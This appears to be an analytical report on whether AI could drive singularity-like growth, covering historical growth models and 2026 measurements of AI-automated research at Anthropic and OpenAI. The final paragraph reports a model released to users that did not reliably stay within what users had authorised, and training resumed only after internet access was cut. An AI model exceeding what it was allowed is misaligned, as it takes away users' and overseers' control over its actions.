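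A new battery material also takes a minimum time to test, even though it needs no patients. A thousand charging cycles of four hours each take five and a half months, however many cells a laboratory tests at once. A manufacturer then has to build a factory. Suppose that discovery takes three years, testing two, and scaling up four. If AI cuts these to 0.1, one and two years, the material reaches the market 2.9 times as fast. If robots then cut scaling up from two years to one, it arrives 4.3 times as fast. Automated industry can therefore shorten the slowest stage of developing a new battery, but it would speed up development much less for a drug whose effects take years to appear.

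### Research or everything else

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* questions whether AI would change the economy mainly through research. It uses official estimates for the United States, where output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. Total factor productivity accounted for 0.8 points of that growth. Privately funded R&D contributed 0.2 points, or about 0.4 with public research included, so R&D produced only about a fifth of the growth in output per hour. About half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

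These figures also make it less likely that faster research would produce a century of progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse attribute all growth in total factor productivity to research. If only half of it comes from R&D, multiplying the effect of research by ten would raise productivity growth from 0.8 to 4.4 per cent a year, a 5.5-fold increase rather than a tenfold one.

Epoch AI accepts that a technology that automated only R&D would be very valuable and would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But American employers spend about twenty times as much on ordinary labour as on research labour, so it expects far more value from automating everything else. The larger economy could then reinvest its output, and growth might reach ten times its present rate or more. Epoch AI therefore agrees that the eventual change could be very large, but disagrees that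 it would come mainly from automating research.

Epoch AI's second argument is that research jobs are harder to automate than they look. It judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists do need nothing beyond abstract reasoning, including just one of the five most important. The others include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. Epoch AI argues that by the time AI and robots could do all of that, they could also do most other jobs, and companies would already be using them there.

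Epoch AI anticipates the objection that these figures understate the value of research because many of a discovery's benefits go to people who did not pay for it. It replies that even if all growth in total factor productivity came from R&D, a 1 per cent increase in research spending would raise output by only about half as much as a 1 per cent increase in labour. In an online discussion of the article, a co-author added that the argument does not require AI to remain worse than people at anything.

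There are still two reasons for caution. Economic value is a poor measure of some technologies, since a cure for cancer would matter far more to people than its effect on output suggests. Past shares of growth also come from an economy in which skilled researchers were scarce. They are weak evidence about MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario, which has a million times as much research labour and is well outside the data that either side uses.

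The argument about research jobs is stronger for medicine than for AI R&D, which Chan and colleagues expect machines to automate early. Both views could be right. Machines would then take over most AI research first, then a large share of ordinary jobs, and only later most research in fields that need laboratories. By the time they reached the takeover threshold for all R&D, automation would have been disrupting the labour market for years, and few people would be surprised.

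## What long-run growth data say about a singularity

Long records of population and economic output are another way to check whether growth can accelerate towards a singularity. In the 1960 *Science* paper *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot calculated that the human population would become infinite on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. The day has passed, and the world has a little over 8 billion people.

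### The doomsday curve

Most animals breed more slowly as they become crowded, because they compete for food and attract predators. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might be different. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming natural hazards and might therefore grow faster. They assumed that the percentage growth rate rises with a power of the population, and estimated that power from 24 published figures for world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best fit was

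N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

where N is the population and τ is the number of years left until late 2026. This is very nearly a hyperbola, the curve that the equation dA/dt = kA^p gives when p is 2. Each doubling takes about half of the time that remains.

| Year | Population on the curve | Time to the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.19 billion | 517 years |
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 64 years |
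| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 34 years |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 17 years |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 3.5 years |
| 2024 | 63 billion | 1.4 years |

The 24 figures typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent. The predicted date was also fairly stable. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that, using the population history up to their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But the formula fails for the very distant past, because it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

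The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026) that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The calculated date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

Population growth peaked at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. Matching the hyperbolic curve required only 1.6 per cent growth that year, but 1.9 per cent by 1975 and 3 per cent by 1994, while actual growth was slowing. Sandberg cites the systems theorist Francis Heylighen, who dates the departure from hyperbolic growth to the 1970s. Total population fell below the curve later because it had been above it. Umpleby's 1987 paper was still titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". IBTimes UK says the population fell below the curve around 1993, though Willms,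 in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has it still ahead in 1994.

Growth slowed mainly because people chose to have fewer children, as contraception became easier to get, more women had an education and a job, and more families lived in cities. There was also a biological limit. Slate Star Codex Abridged's *1960* argues that a population can at most double each generation, even in ideal conditions. With 25-year generations, the curve would have broken that limit in the late 1970s, about fifty years before the predicted infinity. The exact limit is debatable, since a population of large families can more than double in a generation, but no population can double every seventeen months. Ord describes the same obstacle for AI, whose generation time also cannot shrink to zero.

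### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues had a curve but only a loose explanation for it. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, proposed a mechanism. A larger population includes more people who might invent something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Sandberg sets out the model with A for technology, L for population and Y for output:

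dA/dt = BLA

Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α)

The first equation makes the percentage growth rate of technology proportional to population, with B setting the pace. In the second, α is between 0 and 1, so output rises less than proportionally with population. This happens in a farming society because the land doesn't grow. Kremer then assumed that people have more children whenever there is food to spare, so output per person always returns to subsistence level. Better technology therefore leads to more people and not to richer ones. Together these assumptions give

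dL/dt = [B(1−α)/α] L²

The exponent is 2, almost exactly what von Foerster found. If the population doubles, its percentage growth rate doubles as well.

Kremer tested this against estimates going back a million years and found, as Ord summarises, that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to the population at the time. His other test used a natural experiment, in which rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several populations off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans reached the smaller ones, and they had. Europe, Asia and Africa together had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, while the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out.

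The regional comparison is useful because it does not depend on the growth rates of ancient populations. It has only five cases, though, and large regions had other advantages, such as more plants and animals suited to farming. The comparison supports the claim that population size helped technology advance, but it does not show that the exponent was 2.

In the twentieth century, more output stopped leading to more people. As incomes rose, parents had fewer children and spent more on each. Heylighen suggests that these better-educated children contribute more to technology, so progress could keep accelerating after population stopped doing so. Sandberg describes an extension of Kremer's model in which both people and equipment contribute to research. Technology can then become infinite even with a constant population, if the exponents on equipment and existing knowledge add up to more than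 1. AI systems that do research would be equipment of this kind.

Hyperbolic growth can also end in other ways. In a 1979 model by the political scientist Rein Taagepera, population and technology first grow hyperbolically while using up natural resources. If the resources run out, population levels off and probably declines. If recycling becomes good enough in time, hyperbolic growth continues for longer. If the population becomes very large while resources remain, growth slows to a double exponential. Growth in the model never reaches a singularity, but it can switch from one kind to another very quickly.

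### One curve or three eras

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) instead fits estimates of world output over the same history with three eras of steady exponential growth, joined by fairly short transitions. Output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting and every 909 years once they farmed. It would double every 6.3 years if industry completely dominated the economy, but has recently doubled about every 23 years.

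Output grew about 246 times as fast in the farming era as in the hunting era, and about 144 times as fast in the industrial era as in the farming era. If another transition brought a similar jump, output would double every nine to sixteen days. With a starting doubling time of 15 years instead of 6.3, the same ratios give a new doubling time of three to five and a half weeks. Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested that a new era might begin within about a century. The evidence is weak because the pattern consists of only two jumps. It also doesn't identify what would cause a third, though machines that can replace workers are an obvious candidate.

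If growth follows a hyperbola, its rate should have been rising all along and should keep rising. In Hanson's account, the rate can stay steady for centuries, then jump within a few decades. The slowdown since the 1960s fits the hyperbola poorly but is consistent with Hanson's account, which doesn't require the rate to keep rising within an era.

Ancient data are too poor to decide between the two accounts. On von Foerster's curve, annual population growth rises from 0.05 per cent in the first century to 0.10 per cent in the year 1000. Doubling every 909 years during the farming era means growth of a constant 0.08 per cent a year. But if the true population in AD 1 was 50 per cent higher than the estimate, average annual growth over the next thousand years was 0.04 percentage points lower than it appears. That error is larger than the difference between the two accounts at either date. Ben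 Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, argued more broadly in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that estimates for the distant past are often little more than guesses, and that the evidence for a steady acceleration before the Industrial Revolution is weak.

David Roodman of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy tried to allow for chance in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He fitted world output since 10,000 BC with an equation in which growth depends on the size of the economy and on random shocks. He estimated an exponent of about 1.55, which means that each doubling of output raised the growth rate by about 46 per cent. In half of his simulations of the future, output became infinite by 2047.

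Roodman did not regard this as a forecast of infinite output, and the model fits the last two centuries badly. Growth was faster in the nineteenth century than in most of its simulations, and has been slower in recent decades. A likely reason is that the model treats each shock as independent of the last, whereas industrialisation and falling birth rates lasted for generations. Adding chance produces a range of dates, but the range is only as reliable as the equation and the estimates for ancient times behind it.

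### Signs in the modern economy

Modern economic statistics are far better. The economist William Nordhaus used them in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) to look for symptoms of an approaching break. His question was whether information technology can substitute for labour and other inputs. If it can, firms should buy more and more of it as it gets cheaper, until growth depends mainly on capital that the economy can produce for itself. Several things should then be visible well before the break:

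- People spend a growing share of their money on information goods. Nordhaus found no general shift of this kind, because falling prices had largely offset the growth in quantities.
- Productivity grows faster and faster. It had slowed.
- Wages accelerate, because each worker has ever more capital to work with. They had not.
- The owners of capital receive a growing share of income. They did, but the rise was slow.
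- Information technology makes up a growing share of all capital. It did, also slowly.

Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. Even if the two rising trends continued, it would be many decades away. His data end before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so they don't cover any effect of recent AI. A wave of data-centre building would affect the last indicator first, but this would be weak evidence by itself, because companies also buy a lot of equipment in investment booms that end in disappointment. Productivity is a better test because it rises only if the equipment proves useful, though the rise may come years later.

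The tests also depend on the break developing across the whole economy. If AI research accelerated inside a few companies, as in a software intelligence explosion, the five indicators might not change much beforehand.

### Milestones chosen from the present

Some arguments for acceleration use lists of major events instead of measured quantities. Kurzweil plotted milestones from the origin of life to the computer, taken from more than a dozen lists, and showed that the gaps between them shrink steadily towards the present. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had assembled the lists, fitted an S-shaped curve to similar milestones and concluded instead that the pace of change was near its peak and would soon decline.

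The problem is the choice of milestones. People remember the recent past in more detail, so a list may include the telephone, television and the internet within a little over a century but only one or two events from an entire prehistoric age. Suppose important inventions come once every hundred years, and a historian picks one from between 6,400 and 3,200 years ago, one from the next 1,600 years, one from the next 800, and so on. The gaps between her milestones will roughly halve, even though the pace of invention never changed. A historian who chose milestones the same way a thousand years earlier would have found the gaps shrinking toward her own time.

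It therefore helps to check whether the predicted date depends on when the prediction is made. By von Foerster's reckoning, Charlemagne and Napoleon would have predicted roughly the right date, which is unlikely if the acceleration came only from selective memory. Population figures may be inaccurate, but they include people regardless of how memorable they are.

### How soon acceleration becomes visible

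Even with perfect data, random variation can hide an acceleration in growth for some time. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long an ideal observer of AI research would need to detect an acceleration. In its model, ideas arrive at random times, and each multiplies AI capability by the same factor. The average time between ideas stays the same if growth is exponential, but if growth is accelerating, each idea makes the next ones arrive sooner.

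The observer records when each idea arrives and decides once, after a fixed number of ideas, which process is under way. Her chance of error must be at most 5 per cent, whichever process it is. Li and colleagues give her large advantages. She sees every idea, and she knows the initial rate and exactly how much each idea would raise it if growth were accelerating. She also knows that any acceleration began with the first idea on her record. Their example uses Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β, with an initial growth rate that would double capability every 4.5 months.

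| Effect of each idea on capability | Ideas needed | Average months until the decision | Average months left before the model reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| Raises it by 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubles it | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Multiplies it by ten | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

Acceleration is much easier to detect when progress comes in small steps. If each idea raises capability by 1 per cent, it raises the arrival rate of ideas by only 0.4 per cent, but the observer sees so many ideas that she can recognise the trend when the rate has risen by about two-thirds. If each idea doubles capability, she has only a few irregular gaps between ideas to compare, and she cannot be confident until ideas are arriving at about eleven times their initial rate. If each idea multiplies capability by ten, she has on average about eight days left once she can be confident.

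For small ideas, the number needed is approximately

n = 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ is the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each idea. For 1 per cent ideas ℓ is about 0.0039, which gives 129, close to the exact answer of 130. Halving ℓ requires only about 59 per cent more ideas, because the difference between the two processes keeps growing as the record gets longer.

A real observer would have a harder task. If she did not know the initial rate, Li and colleagues think she would need about 59 per cent more ideas, though they have not proved it. If she did not know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number of ideas would be enough, because the acceleration could always be too weak to detect. Checking after every new idea would also produce more false alarms than the 5 per cent limit allows. Ideas are also hard to count: OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts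 by an AI system in October 2026, and a day later the collection had three fewer because of a sign error. But someone inside an AI company would have evidence that the model leaves out, such as plans for the next system.

No one has measured the size of real ideas, and Li and colleagues stress that their dates are not forecasts. But their calculation weakens the assumption that people could wait for clear evidence of an explosion before responding. With ideas that double capability, the model reaches infinity after 19 months on average, and in 90 per cent of cases after about 10 to 32 months. The observer's uncertainty about the remaining time shrinks only in proportion to that time. To have a 95 per cent chance of completing a twelve-month response, she would have to begin while the expected doubling time was still at least 5.6 months. In this example it starts at 4.5 months, so even an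 immediate response would have less than a 95 per cent chance of finishing in time.

Uncertainty about the returns to research, r, matters even more for long delays. If r is drawn from a distribution that matches Ho and Whitfill's range for computer vision, it has a 74 per cent chance of exceeding 1. In those cases the median time to infinity is 17 months, but the time exceeds five years in 15 per cent of them and ten years in 7 per cent. The average time is infinite because values of r barely above 1 give extremely long waits. The model can therefore give a meaningful median date for the singularity, but not a meaningful expected date.

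The observer in this experiment also has only two possibilities to choose between. Ord shows that without such strong assumptions, no measurement of returns over a limited period can settle whether growth will become singular. Suppose AI capability A grows at the rate A^1.5 until it reaches a million times its starting level of 1, and at the rate 1,000A from then on. Up to a million, every measurement fits a curve that reaches infinity in finite time, but growth afterwards is only exponential. Conversely, capability could grow more slowly than exponentially for years, then reach a level at which returns rise enough to produce a singularity.

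Ord still counts returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as some evidence against it. He recommends also watching whether the returns are rising or falling, and how quickly and how far developers can shorten the generation time. Similar information would have helped in 1960, when the available population figures gave no sign that the curve was about to fail. A demographer could have pointed out that people take about two decades to grow up before having children.

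## How far AI research is automated in 2026, and whether it has sped up

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published measurements of how much of their own research AI does, and the research organisation METR spent eleven weeks checking whether progress at Anthropic had sped up. These figures are a more direct test of whether AI research is accelerating than world output is, because an acceleration would appear inside AI companies first.

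### How much of the work AI does

AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic also tracks the share of its R&D that its AI model, Claude, "leads", meaning that Claude completes the work with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so any bias in their judgements would distort that share.

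Measured by code alone, machines have done most of the work at Anthropic since May at the latest. If only tasks that people supervise from a distance count, machines did 26 per cent in August. Their share of hours could be above or below half. In the example laboratory, writing 80 per cent of the code accounts for only 24 per cent of the hours. But the 26 per cent figure leaves out tasks that Claude carries out under closer supervision, which also count towards the takeover threshold. Neither measure includes how long people spent on each task in a base year, which is needed to settle the question.

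OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update with data up to October, measures how often coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code to complete a task, succeed without help. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their estimated success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them, and 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models.

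An agent's success rate overstates the share of work it saves, because people have to find out which attempts failed. Suppose researchers give an agent 100 tasks of three hours each and spend 20 minutes checking each result. With 23 successes, the agent saves 69 hours of work, but checking takes 33 hours, so the net saving is 36 hours out of 300. With 46 successes, the net saving is 105 hours. Doubling the success rate almost triples the net saving because the checking time stays the same. Even with 46 successes, the team finishes these tasks only about one and a half times as fast as it would without the agent.

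AI's share at OpenAI may be higher when measured by money. The median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62 per cent more than in September, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. The median is about what a person paid $600,000 a year costs per working day. But OpenAI calculated these amounts from the prices it charges customers, which are probably well above its own costs, and heavy use does not show that the results were worth the money.

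Other company statements describe how widely staff use AI but do not give its share of the work. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance, and Google as saying that its staff use AI, to varying degrees, in almost all coding, technical design and generation of research ideas.

People still do most of the choosing, though AI has made some progress there. Chan and colleagues mention AI systems that sometimes predicted better than human experts which research ideas would work. They also describe an automated pipeline that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. These are selected successes, and one accepted workshop paper is little evidence of how often such a pipeline fails. GPT-6 could not solve some of OpenAI's research debugging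 problems that experienced staff can solve in hours or days. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that METR had concluded AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

AI is also helping to train newer models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it said that, for the first time, other models had played a significant role in supervising the training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is OpenAI's first public model to reach the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

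thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists the five tests in the self-improvement section of OpenAI's safety report:

- find out why a failed OpenAI experiment went wrong;
- write a program that performs a calculation faster than an existing one on an OpenAI chip;
- shorten the time needed to train a small language model;
- improve a trained model at a given task within a fixed budget;
- train a model on data from a machine-learning competition.

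These are real parts of AI R&D, and thezvi describes the improvement on the third as a huge jump. But each test has a set goal and a clear measure of success, so a high score does not show that a model can decide which experiments are worth running. This may be one reason OpenAI says people remain central to its research.

### What eight times as much code is worth

Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. The Decoder noted that the real productivity gain was unclear. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argued that if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, every standard economic model implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic achieves.

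A simple version of such a model shows how the inference works. Suppose that research output depends on code and on all other work, such as designing experiments:

output = code^a × other work^(1 − a)

Here a is the weight of coding. If a is one half and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code produces about 2.8 (√8) times as much research. If a is 0.3, coding's share of hours in the example laboratory, it produces only 1.9 times as much. In this version, research output more than doubles only if a is greater than one third.

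The weakest assumption is that the new code is as valuable as the old. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, and research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could at most double the output of both. Code output could then rise eightfold only if researchers were writing a lot of code they previously wouldn't have bothered with. A commenter on Kwa's article similarly describes a team that can test more product ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR also disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

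Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls at Anthropic, users of its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that is double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and making individuals more productive does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

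A more general reason to doubt such answers is that people can overestimate how much time AI saves them. When METR (2026) surveyed AI use in May, it cited research in which people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by 40 percentage points on average. With an error of that size, someone who thinks AI made a task 20 per cent shorter may have taken 20 per cent longer. METR added that surveys usually find larger gains than experiments do, though it is hard to say how much they exaggerate.

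OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its compute. If 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without them, each achieves about 1.7 times as much. The gain is smaller if people are less productive in larger teams, since 100 people then do less than 1.7 times the work of 60. These answers are opinions, but they suggest a gain far below 12-fold.

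### Whether progress at Anthropic has doubled

To measure the speed of AI progress, Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Anthropic's version includes internal tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Before the recent acceleration, scores normally rose at a steady rate of about 15 points a year.

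In spring 2026, estimates of the acceleration depended on when it was assumed to have begun. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives two of Anthropic's estimates. If the trend changed with the model Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose 1.86-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it changed with the next model, Opus 4.6, growth rose more than fourfold, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. The second estimate depends heavily on Claude Mythos Preview, which came two months after Opus 4.6 and scored about 8 points more, a gain that used to take about six months. That gain could have been the beginning of a faster trend or a single jump from an unusually large model.

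METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports the faster trend. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and using data from Anthropic on training compute, staffing, internal surveys and the scores of unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, they thought Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

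Three unreleased models finished training between July and October, and they show that the faster growth continued after Mythos. They fit poorly with the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue for that view.

| Estimate for Anthropic's models | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
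|---|---|
| Company report on Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 times |
| Company report on Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7 times |
| METR's main estimate, with unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| METR's estimates with other ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

The last two rows, from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), are a reason for caution. Anthropic may have sped up partly by catching up with its competitors. thezvi notes that Epoch AI's index now puts Anthropic's Fable 5.2 about level with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas Anthropic used to trail OpenAI. A company that is behind can copy known methods and concentrate on the skills the index measures, neither of which advances the frontier. The estimate of 1.4 is therefore probably a better measure of how much the frontier has sped up than 1.9, which describes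 only one company.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two further limits that METR acknowledges. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like acceleration. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other work. For example, a system could become twice as good at debugging each year without getting better at deciding what its users need.

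METR is confident that Anthropic did not speed up by increasing its training compute faster than before. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the present acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Taken at face value, a rise in pace from 1 to 1.9 would mean that AI accounted for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. This added contribution would be 38 per cent of the new pace, less than half of all progress. AI's total contribution is larger, since AI was already helping before October 2025.

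Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic was entitled to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says its own researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain how to interpret much of that evidence. McCandlish defended the cuts by saying that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would help other developers go faster. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, so it had a financial interest in how investors saw its progress. But thezvi says METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding.

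A doubling of the pace also matters for Anthropic's safety rules, which include thresholds for automated R&D. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands.

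The thresholds are hard to apply partly because Anthropic's earlier evidence was weak. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report in May and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Six months later, METR concluded that this had probably happened, mostly through AI assisting human researchers.

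### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Progress can double in speed and then continue at the new pace without speeding up further. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether AI progress is now accelerating in a self-sustaining way, meaning it would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers, the amount of compute and all other outside inputs stayed the same.

Their model follows one round of feedback. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research effort improves the algorithms further. The acceleration is self-sustaining if

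(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

The three factors are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one quantity for each 1 per cent change in another. For example, a 10 per cent gain in the efficiency of algorithms might make AI 10 per cent more capable by some measure, which might add 4 per cent to the research effort. If the return to research is 1.5, the algorithms would eventually improve by another 6 per cent. The product of the three factors is then 0.6, which is below 1, so each round of improvement would be smaller than the last.

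The return to research is the r in earlier estimates. After full automation, if the workforce grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, the other two factors multiply to 1 and only the condition on r remains. Before full automation, the product of those two factors can be much smaller than 1.

Cunningham and colleagues then measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index. They calculate that, to sustain the acceleration, each additional point must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive, which would double productivity about every five points. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has added about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, a doubling about every eight points.

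Falling short of the threshold does not make the feedback unimportant. Since 9 is 0.6 of 15, a gain of one point leads, roughly speaking, to another 0.6 points, which lead to another 0.36, and so on. The total is

1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5

If the feedback stayed at this strength, AI progress would eventually be about two and a half times as fast as without the feedback, but it would not keep accelerating. The doubling that METR found at Anthropic is therefore compatible with feedback below the threshold. At a ratio of 0.9, progress would be 10 times as fast, so it could become very fast before the acceleration was self-sustaining.

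The 9 per cent figure could be too high, because it depends on reported productivity gains, which people tend to overestimate. It could also be too low, because Cunningham and colleagues published it in September, before METR's assessment, and they think the feedback has been getting stronger. Chan and colleagues likewise judge that the gains have not reached the threshold but that those from newer systems are probably approaching it. The 15 per cent figure is uncertain too. Published estimates of how fast training algorithms as a whole improve range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what share of their R&D budgets companies spend on running AI for research.

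The acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broader ones useful in the rest of the economy. Feedback requires only the first kind. Many algorithms are easy to test, so AI could keep getting better at optimising them while improving slowly at management, teaching or laboratory science. AI companies would then report accelerating progress on their tests, while most businesses would notice much less. The evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI fits either narrow or broad acceleration, because it comes mostly from tasks with clear answers.

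METR found no sign that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithmic ideas would stop progress at Anthropic in the next twelve months. It is not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public report. Some limits may also appear later. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Developers increasingly train models on the models' own attempts at problems. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can quickly check the answers, but it is unclear how well it works in other fields.

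Some forecasters extrapolate from Anthropic's figures for the share of work that Claude leads. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's projection that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could come close to full automation by the end of that year. Even a straight line from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August would reach 50 per cent in January 2027 and 100 per cent in November 2027. But five months is a short record, and companies usually automate the easiest tasks first, so the line could flatten long before it reached 100 per cent. OpenAI has a somewhat later target of March 2028 for an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment.

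Tests will also become less useful for tracking this progress. Once models solve nearly every task in a test, further improvement hardly changes the score, and people need more time to create longer, harder tasks and to complete them for comparison with the models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most important for AI research were getting harder to measure in public models. Public models also lag behind the ones companies use internally, as the effect of the unreleased models on Anthropic's trend shows.

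How fast AI progresses also depends on what companies decide to do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down in September, while METR was still working on its assessment. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that month, partly because the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. OpenAI also briefly stopped training its most capable systems and, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), resumed only after cutting off their internet access.
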